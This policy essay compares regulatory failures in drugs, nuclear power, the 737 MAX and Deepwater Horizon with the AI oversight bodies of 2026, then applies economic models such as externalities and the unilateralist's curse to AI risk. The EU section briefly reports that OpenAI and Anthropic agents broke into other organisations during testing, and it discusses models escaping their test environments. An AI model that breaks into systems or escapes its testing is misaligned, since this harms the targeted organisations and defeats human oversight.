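Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether consumers gained from the 1962 drug law. The number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Using the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size, he estimated that there would have been about 41 a year after 1962 without the law. The number of new drugs in the United States also fell relative to Britain, from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

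A fall in the number of new drugs would be good for patients if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors and patients would have found out and stopped buying them. But new drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and still had 8.3% after four, although their prices had fallen slightly relative to older drugs. From this he estimated that consumers wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the first year that a typical year's new drugs were on sale. The same drugs gave them about $43 million of value beyond what they paid.

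After the law, the first-year gain was only $9.9 million. Including later years, Peltzman estimated a net loss of $330 million to $400 million for each year's new drugs. That was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, when Americans spent $5.2 billion a year on them.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that buyers can tell within four years whether a drug works. Many illnesses pass without treatment, so a useless drug can seem to cure them. The magazine Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject consumers' choices as a measure of effectiveness, and those defenders had good reason to reject them. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved before the law and found 1,051 ineffective.

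Peltzman partly anticipated this objection. He compared his results with expert evaluations of drugs and still found a net loss. But his main estimate left out other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, which outnumbered the drugs he counted by seven to one. If many of those were useless, the law may have saved consumers more than he estimated. He also left the law's effects on safety to a longer study. Later comparisons with Britain showed that drug research had become less productive there too, though by less, so the law probably caused only part of the American decline.

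Later research suggests that whether the FDA is too lax or too cautious depends on the disease. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what chance of approving a useless drug the agency should accept for each disease, given how much harm the disease does. The usual limit is 2.5%. They found that it should be 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual limit is much too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

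In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. In 2020, when the pandemic made the harm from delay obvious, regulators accelerated the approval of vaccines, and *Peltzman Revisited*, using newer evidence, found that this had unprecedented net benefits.

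### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission originally both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Critics thought this made it a weak regulator, so Congress gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. A company cannot build or run a reactor without the NRC's permission. The NRC takes the blame if it allows a dangerous reactor, but it does not have to replace the electricity that a safe reactor would have produced if it refuses one. It also charges applicants by the hour for most reviews, so a long review costs the applicant more than the agency.

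Building too few reactors could lead to many deaths. A 2007 study in The Lancet estimated that air pollution from European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A typical large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a year's delay could cause about 200 deaths if coal plants like those ran instead. The number would be much smaller with cleaner coal plants or gas, and in either case nobody could identify the victims.

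Until 2023, no US reactor had gone from first application to producing power entirely under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). People disagree about how much of this is the regulator's fault. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that repeatedly tightened rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to redesign half-finished plants and pay interest while they waited.

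A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the cost rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. These figures do not show that the regulator was blameless, because if a rule change halts construction, the idle workers and their supervisors are counted as labour costs.

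Other evidence also points to several causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities cancelled many orders for plants they no longer needed. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, reduced its construction costs over time by building the same designs repeatedly. In the United States, NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million developing a small reactor and preparing its application. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, about six years after NuScale had applied. Slow licensing had made the reactor more expensive, but even with the design certified, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project that November because its expected costs had risen.

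### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the agency's behalf, supervised by fewer than 50 people in an FAA office. An international team of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing had given information about the software in fragments to separate groups, so FAA staff had trouble understanding how the whole system would behave. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who were working for the FAA.

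The majority staff of the House transportation committee was harsher in September 2020, calling the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". They found that Boeing employees whose job included representing the FAA had sometimes not told the agency about problems they knew of. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

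The FAA's oversight was lax mainly because the agency relied on Boeing's expertise. Delegation can be sensible, since Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft best and the FAA could not have hired enough people to repeat their work. But Boeing was trying to match a new aircraft from its rival Airbus, and it paid the people who checked its designs. The FAA's former mandate to promote air travel as well as regulate its safety is a weaker explanation, because Congress removed promotion from the agency's formal mission in 1996.

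The FAA's behaviour after the first crash is harder to explain by a lack of information. The agency itself estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. Grounding the aircraft would have caused an immediate loss to Boeing and its customers, whereas nobody could yet identify the future victims. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

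### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded in January 2011 that revenue had repeatedly taken priority over safety.

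The agency was also understaffed, with 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and oil companies could pay a good petroleum engineer far more than the government did. No federal rule required the pressure test that BP's crew misread shortly before the explosion. The agency had approved BP's spill plan, which listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live in the Gulf. Someone had evidently copied part of the plan from one for the Arctic, and nobody at the agency had read it carefully enough to object.

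Some officials were also too close to the industry. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in May 2010 that staff at a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies in earlier years. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. There is less evidence that such conduct contributed to this accident than there is for low funding and the pursuit of revenue. The prospect of an industry job may also make some officials stricter, since companies may want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly.

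The government then became more cautious. It suspended most deepwater drilling for about five months, including on rigs with no known fault, and split the agency so that its safety inspectors no longer worked for the officials who collected the revenue.

### What happens when the agency does nothing

All four agencies had a duty, in some form, to approve products before sale, so that duty does not fully explain which of them were cautious. The cases differ more in what happened if officials did nothing. After 1962, a drug stayed off the market until the FDA decided on it. At the FAA, Boeing's employees could complete most of the checks unless officials stepped in. The drilling agency had 30 days to review an exploration plan.

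| | What happened if officials did nothing | Who knew most about the product | Other pressure on the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs after 1962 | The drug stayed off the market | The company, but it had to prove its case | Memory of thalidomide |
| Nuclear power | Nobody built the reactor | The company, but it had to prove its case | Fear of another accident after 1979 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's employees completed most checks | Boeing | Boeing's race with Airbus |
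| Offshore drilling | A short deadline favoured approval | The oil company | Revenue from drilling |

An official who has to sign an approval is easy to blame if the product causes harm. If the product goes ahead without a clear decision, responsibility is spread among the company, its delegates and several offices, so each official feels less responsible for any harm. To stop the product, an official then has to take a visible step that the company will fight.

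A long safe period can also lead an agency to make lax decisions. American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the 737 MAX crashes, and before Deepwater Horizon, no offshore well had caused a comparable spill in American waters since 1969. The FDA and NRC both tightened their rules after frightening events.

Four famous cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and they are a biased sample. A lax agency becomes famous when bad luck leads to a disaster, so many others may have been equally lax without one. Excessive caution is noticed only when an economist looks for products that never reached the market.

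### AI agencies in late 2026

A developer can sell a frontier model without approval from any of the main AI agencies in Europe or the United States, so if officials do nothing, the release goes ahead. The drug and nuclear cases are therefore poor guides to how these agencies are likely to err at present.

| Body | Money or staff | Access to models | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
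| EU AI Office | 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety | Can require it | Can order changes and impose fines |
| US federal testing centre | $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| California's attorney general and emergency office | Existing state agencies | No right to test models | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
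| New York's new AI office | Part of the state's financial regulator | No right to test models | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European Union

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August the office has been able to request documents, access models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, 3% would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's largest fine for a single violation.

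The EU AI Office has a small staff for its job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that of its 145 employees, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

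Only a few companies build frontier models, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that governments can therefore monitor these companies without a huge increase in staff. But dividing the 38 safety employees among eight developers would leave fewer than five for each. The FAA had several times as many people overseeing Boeing and still missed the fault.

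The office used its powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests in late August. Some developers had to explain their security, outside testing and monitoring, and more than 30 companies had to account for the material they had used to train their models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

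*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that an oversight office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents had broken into other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found these insufficient. This is a better first response than the FAA's after the first 737 MAX crash, although asking questions is much easier for a regulator than ordering a company to stop.

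The break-ins also exposed a gap in the law because they happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if a court accepts this reading, the office may have little power over tests until a model escapes.

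Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said there was a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. But Soares reports that when the European Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". An official who considers fining an American AI developer has to expect a similar reaction, which is a visible downside of acting.

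The office is therefore most likely to err by being too lax about severe risks that are hard to test, and it may be too strict about duties that are easy to check. A small team can check whether 30 companies have published a summary of their training data, but to judge whether a model could escape from its test environment, it needs engineers, who are scarce. The penalties are also higher for harms with visible victims. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 7% of turnover for violating the ban on non-consensual sexual images, more than twice the limit for breaking the rules on severe risks from frontier models.

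### The United States

The Commerce Department runs the federal government's testing centre, which was called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic spent $10 million on computing and infrastructure about every five hours in the first half of 2026.

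The centre cannot order a developer to do anything, and its leadership keeps changing. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

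Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of its senior officials there. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters say the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Critics fear officials could soften or withhold its findings to please the industry.

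The critics fear a conflict of aims like the one at the drilling agency, which was responsible for both safety and revenue. The administration wants the centre to assess dangers, but it also wants the United States to dominate AI. A poor test result for a leading American model would serve the first aim but embarrass people pursuing the second. So far the critics' evidence is the centre's silence and its changing chain of command, and no one has shown that officials altered a result.

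An executive order of June 2026 set up a separate system for measuring how well models can hack, which developers can choose to join. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer first releases it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House also chose not to publish its wider framework for evaluating frontier models.

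Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public test of hacking skills could help hackers. But it also makes officials less likely to be blamed for either kind of error. If they overlook a danger, the public may never learn that they examined the model, and if they delay a safe model, its users won't know why. The developer does know, so most complaints will come from the developer, usually about delay. Under a 30-day limit with no power to refuse, the release goes ahead even if officials are still uncertain when the time runs out.

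All of this makes the centre more likely to be too lax. Congress could change the centre's position. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise money for it. The bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but would not by itself give the centre power over developers. OpenAI has also asked for the centre to receive more money and support, though a developer can sincerely want a competent tester and still prefer one that cannot stop a release.

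### The United Kingdom and the American states

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and can afford much more of its own testing. It is part of a government department, but it has no legal right to examine a model or block its release. Developers give it access voluntarily and could stop if they disliked its methods or findings. This dependence and the British government's wish to attract AI companies both give it a reason to be tactful.

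On the other hand, the institute does not approve products, so it can report a danger without having to choose between a company's launch and the public's safety. But no British regulator has a clear duty to act on its findings. The institute is therefore unlikely to keep useful products off the market, and more likely to discover a danger that nobody then stops.

American states have legal powers but no comparable laboratories. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that understand their products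 better than it does.

The attorneys general of California and New York are elected. Voters mostly notice visible protection, so both have more to gain from suing a company that has hurt identifiable people than from challenging a safety plan that looks adequate on paper, which would also require technical staff. States may therefore be strict about late reports and missing documents but lax about a dangerous model that has not yet caused an accident.

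A serious accident could quickly make some of these agencies more cautious. The drug law, the grounding of the 737 MAX and the halt to drilling all followed events that frightened the public. If legislators responded to an AI disaster by requiring approval before release, the lost benefits that Peltzman looked for would become a realistic worry. Those losses could be even greater for AI because developers change their models almost weekly, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. An agency that had to approve every change would delay security fixes as well as dangerous changes, while one that approved only the first version would soon be responsible for a product it had never tested.

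## When do comparisons with markets and elections fit?

Drug and nuclear regulation are poor guides to today's AI agencies, and comparing AI developers with polluting factories, ordinary companies or voters can also mislead. Each comparison works only under certain conditions, and a comparison that fits a chatbot's errors may not fit human extinction.

### What each comparison needs

A polluting factory is the textbook example of an externality. The example works only if the smoke harms people who have no say in running the factory, and the owner knows this but keeps polluting because it is cheaper. If the owner sincerely believes the smoke is harmless, part of the problem is that they don't know about the harm.

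A product market rewards safety if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Buyers who don't understand a product in advance can learn from its failures, if they buy often and survive the failures. Askell and colleagues add that the company needs accurate information about its own product, and must expect to deal with its customers and regulators for long enough to care about its reputation.

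The ignorance that Downs and Caplan described depends on each voter being too small to affect the result.

The table shows whether these conditions hold for everyday product failures (a chatbot gives a traveller bad advice), misuse (a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers) and catastrophic loss of control (an AI system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it).

| Condition | Everyday failures | Misuse by third parties | Loss of control |
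|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory:** harm falls on outsiders | Partly, since customers suffer too | Mostly | Yes, but also on the developer |
| **Factory:** the polluter knows of the harm | Usually, from complaints | Partly, since criminals hide | Disputed |
| **Market:** buyers can observe quality | Often | Rarely, and the victim is seldom the buyer | No |
| **Market:** buyers learn from repeated purchases | Yes | Little | No, since one failure may be the last |
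| **Election:** each actor is too small to matter | No, buyers choose for themselves | True of the public, not of developers | True of the public, not of leaders |

The comparison with product markets fits everyday failures best. Tsoy assumes that a chatbot's accidents rise in proportion to the amount of text it handles and fall smoothly as developers add safety training. If that is roughly right, a travel agency whose chatbot has thousands of conversations a day can tell from its own records whether more training is worth the money.

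Markets also protect bystanders when a product's faults endanger the buyer too. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens whose brakes might not have stopped them in time. Drivers pay for good brakes to protect themselves, and pedestrians benefit too. Buyers of self-driving cars have much the same reason to want safety, but buyers of a program that makes sexual images of strangers do not, because the harm falls on other people.

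When the risk is misuse, customers may even reward a developer for being less safe. A fraudster prefers a model that refuses fewer requests, and so do many honest customers who are tired of having harmless requests refused. Better technical control of AI does not remove the problem. *Against racing to AGI* treats misuse as a separate catastrophic risk because a system that faithfully follows its user's wishes will also follow a malicious user's.

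The factory comparison works better for misuse. Askell and colleagues cite facial recognition, which governments can use to suppress political speech. A company that is not liable for such uses may find that safeguards cost more than they bring in, and Microsoft has called for regulation that would make all companies invest in them. But a factory causes its pollution directly, while misuse also requires a criminal, whom the law can punish separately, so it is less clear how much of the harm a developer should pay for.

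### When the polluter breathes the smoke

Developers might be expected to restrain themselves more than polluting factory owners do, because a factory owner can live upwind but a developer could not escape an AI system that threatened everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of zero.

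*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this shared danger does not deter developers. The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in every developer's payoff, so it cancels out when a developer decides whether to deploy now or wait. In the earlier example of two firms racing to build AGI, a firm expected −8 by staying out and −5 by joining. If each firm lost 40 in a catastrophe instead of 20, the figures would be −16 and −13, so the firm would still gain 3 by joining.

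The cancellation holds only if the firm's choice doesn't affect the risk. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 50%, a firm that would lose 20 in a catastrophe would still join, since its expected payoff would be −7.5 instead of −8. A firm that would lose 40 would stay out, since joining would lower its expected payoff from −16 to −17.5. Whether a shared danger deters a developer therefore depends on whether the developer thinks its own choice affects the risk.

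### Are AI employees like voters?

Many voters choose candidates for their charisma or height, even though good government is in their interest. The LessWrong essay on rational voters, described earlier, makes this comparison in reply to people who doubt that anyone would let AI kill everybody when preventing it is in everyone's interest.

The comparison fits members of the public who have no job or savings in the AI industry. They can choose whichever opinion about AI makes them look clever or keeps them from looking strange.

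The comparison with voters fits shareholders less well. A person with a few Alphabet shares cannot change the company's strategy, and selling them only changes who owns them. But an investor who overlooks a scandal that halves the share price loses money, unlike a careless voter. Extinction is different because nobody could profit from having predicted it. Small shareholders therefore resemble voters in their beliefs about extinction, but not about disasters that they and the stock market would survive.

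The comparison is weakest for employees. The essay suggests that an employee could rationally treat an added extinction risk of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, as zero. At $10 million per life, that risk costs the employee $100, but across the world's roughly 8 billion people it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

Suppose the job pays $5 million more over a career than the employee's next best option. The extra pay comes to $62.50 per expected death, so anyone who would give up $63 to save a stranger's life should turn the job down. The essay counts unselfish wishes among a person's interests, so even by its definition, very few people could rationally ignore a risk this large.

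The employee also has far more influence than a voter. If a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, the vote changes that risk by 0.00000005%. The employee's 0.001% is 20,000 times as much. If 3,000 employees each added 0.001%, together they would add about 3 percentage points.

The essay uses 0.001% as an illustration, and the true figure could be much smaller. If the employee refused the job, somebody else would probably take it. But even if the replacement were 99% as productive, refusing would prevent 800 expected deaths, at a cost of $6,250 in lost salary each. At $10 million per life, the salary would outweigh the harm only if refusing prevented less than half an expected death.

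Employees can more easily defend staying if they believe that their work makes AI safer, or that their company is more careful than the one that would replace it. They may be right, and some of them work only on safety. Employees with either belief think they are doing good, so they are not ignoring a small harm.

The essay grants that the analogy does not fit a few company leaders, senior politicians and particular employees, whose decisions have real stakes. It suggests that they might knowingly accept the danger for their own gain if they were reckless enough, which would make them more like the factory owner than the voter. Askell and colleagues often assume that people who run AI companies are motivated only by profit, to study a worst case. They doubt that this is true, but warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

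### Selling a house and leaving office

The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, thinks that AI combines nearly everything that makes externalities hard to fix. A noisy bakery can compensate its neighbours with money or free bread. A polluter cannot bargain with a whole city over air pollution, but the city government can measure the air and set limits. Limiting pollution that crosses borders requires agreement between countries. If the benefits of polluting come now and the harm comes later, politicians have little reason to act. With AI, people also disagree about whether there is any harm.

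Miller contrasts politicians with homeowners, who may care about the distant future even if they are about to move. Suppose a $20,000 roof repair would prevent $40,000 of damage in ten years. At 5% interest, that damage is equivalent to a loss of about $24,600 today, so an informed buyer will pay that much less for the house if the roof is still faulty. An owner selling this year therefore gains about $4,600 by repairing it. A president about to leave office cannot sell a safer country to a successor. Miller's example is American entitlement programmes, whose problems get worse while politicians put off dealing with them.

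Local politics is a partial exception. The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners vote for policies that protect the value of their houses. A town may therefore build a flood wall that will outlast its mayor's career. This works because buyers can compare a protected town with an unprotected one, which they can't do when a risk affects the whole planet.

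A developer's shares are like the house in some ways. Their price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so an owner who plans to sell next month still loses money if investors discover a serious hidden danger. But this requires that investors, like house buyers, can inspect what they are buying. They also lower the price only for harm the company will have to pay for. Miller's contrast between markets and politics largely disappears for extinction, because neither a shareholder nor a president can be rewarded afterwards for having prevented it.

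Fear of extinction may even discourage people from preparing for the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) investigates this fear as a source of impatience and argues that acknowledging the risk can reduce the incentive to prevent it. In the roof example, if everyone expects a 3% chance of extinction each year, they expect only a 74% chance that anybody will be living in the house in ten years. Avoiding the damage is then worth about $18,100 today, less than the repair costs.

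This effect matters most for precautions that take years to produce benefits. It gives little reason to skip a cheap safeguard that works immediately. A precaution that makes extinction less likely also makes every other long-term investment more valuable.

### Bad incentives or sincere disagreement?

Making developers pay for more of the harm does not correct a mistaken belief that the risk is small. The table shows the smallest share of the harm that a developer would have to bear before it would fund the $10 billion safety programme that would halve the chance of a $5 trillion accident.

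| The developer's estimate of the risk | Expected harm prevented, by that estimate | Share the developer would have to bear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250 billion | 4% |
| 1% | $25 billion | 40% |
| 0.1% | $2.5 billion | 400% |

The developer worth $0.8 trillion bears at most 16% of the harm, but it would still buy the programme if it estimated the risk at more than 2.5%. If it estimated the risk at 0.1%, it would not buy the programme even if it were liable for all the harm.

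Some company leaders do not seem to think the risk is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. It also reports that Musk has indicated he takes part because he believes others would build superintelligence without him. Dario Amodei, as noted earlier, has put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These statements suggest that disagreement is not the full explanation, but all three men could believe that AI is dangerous in general and that their own next model is safe.

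Researchers also disagree about the size of the risk. *An International Agreement* cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably thought it less likely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models' agreement does little to settle the question, because they learned from much of the same human writing.

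A company's attitude to liability might help distinguish confidence in its safety from self-interest. A developer worth $0.8 trillion that truly believed the risk of a ruinous accident was 0.01% would expect full liability for one to cost its owners at most $80 million, so it would have little financial reason to fight a law imposing that liability. Companies that fight such laws may be less confident than they sound. But they may also fear that courts will blame them for accidents they did not cause, so their opposition is weak evidence at best.

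Even developers who see no risk of extinction have reasons to race for customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development as a coordination failure and scores its intensity on its own index. The score is about 3,981 when developers take catastrophic risk into account and about 1,000 when they dismiss it. The lower score is comparable to those for climate change and bank runs. The scores depend on how the index is built, but they imply that the race would continue whether everybody believed the risk was small or large.

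### When the most optimistic decide

Optimists are more likely than pessimists to start an AI company. Suppose ten equally capable people consider founding one, and they put the chance of disaster at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If each would go ahead only if their estimate were below 10%, five of them would start companies. The average estimate is 12.3% among all ten, but 4.2% among the five founders. The industry's founders would then be much more optimistic than the whole group, even if money distorted nobody's judgment.

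Selection is only part of the explanation, since Musk and Amodei entered the industry despite their fears. They may think AI is dangerous but be optimistic that their own companies will handle it better than others would.

Optimism also matters when several companies can each do something that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that even if all the companies want only what is best for the world, a harmful action becomes more likely as the number able to take it rises. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

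In their model, an action has a true value V to the world. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act.

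| Number of actors | Chance that at least one takes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |

One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know it, and each had kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it, because they believed the public should be able to scrutinise nuclear policy. Publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is a similar decision. If one developer does it, the others cannot keep that model from criminals by being careful with their own.

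Actors can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where actions are equally likely to be good or bad, and the value of the actions varies about as much as the errors in the actors' estimates of it. Two actors do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54, and four do best with a threshold of 1. An estimate high enough to justify action by a lone actor may therefore be too low when three others could have acted and did not.

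Actors could also take a majority vote, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the choice of voters may bias the result. A vote among those able to act may leave out people who chose not to acquire that ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would exclude the five people in the earlier example who decided against starting a company.

The model probably overstates the danger by treating developers' errors as independent. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they tend to make similar errors. If they all made the same error, the chance of a harmful action would stay at 16% regardless of the number of developers. The model also leaves out profit. A developer that expects to earn billions from an action may go ahead even if it thinks the action is bad for the world. The curse therefore adds to the problem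 of bad incentives, and better incentives alone would not remove the curse.

Some critics think the world needs more unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that history is full of dissidents who were right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might have done harm in the past, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful unilateral acts may be easier to remember than failed ones.

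Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a position between these two. He accepts the model but thinks institutions often contain the problem. A chemist can put forward a promising but risky molecule because later trials exist to catch its side effects. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. In his view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to involve all three.

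His distinction matches the table of conditions. If an entrepreneur is wrong about a chatbot for travel agencies, investors lose money and customers go elsewhere, so society can tolerate many optimists. A system that nobody can control would harm everyone, even if only the most optimistic developer misjudged it.

The curse can also lead to too much caution, because the same arithmetic applies when any one actor can stop something useful. If five agencies each had to approve a beneficial product, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocked it would be 58%. An agreement to slow down that required every developer's consent would have the same weakness, because the developer with the lowest opinion of the agreement could block it for everyone.

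## Which remedies act on which cause?

Even if developers spend too little on safety, a government might not do better. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues for comparing real markets with an ideal government, a practice he called the "nirvana approach". He argued for comparing arrangements that could really exist.

Suppose a law could make a developer adopt the $10 billion safety programme from the earlier example, which would prevent $25 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $15 billion if officials wrote the law well, but developers would spend $20 billion on useless paperwork if they wrote it badly. The law is worth passing only if officials have more than a 57% chance of writing it well. Demsetz's point also applies to critics of government, because an agency that makes many mistakes may still be better than the market without it.

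The main proposals act on different causes, so one of them can work as intended and still miss the largest problem.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | A developer cannot pay for all the harm | Harm too large for any insurer |
| Shared liability | A developer cannot pay, and its rivals don't mind | Harm too large for the whole industry |
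| Tax on expected harm | The harm falls on outsiders | Disagreement about what a test will show |
| Staged release | Developers are more optimistic than the government | Accidents before release |
| Minimum standards | Each company leaves safety to the others | The reward for being first |
| Private regulators | Governments lack technical staff | Risks that nobody can measure |
| Voluntary audits and evaluators | Outsiders cannot see how careful a company is | The reward for being first |

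### Insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay in advance for harm beyond its assets. As Shavell showed, insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. If the insurer can, insurance also weakens the race between developers. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gains one unit by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. A premium that is more than one unit higher for careless developers would remove that gain.

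Ordinary insurance gives developers no reason to monitor one another, because the insurer does the monitoring and pays for accidents. It could also keep newcomers out, since an insurer has little evidence about a company without a track record.

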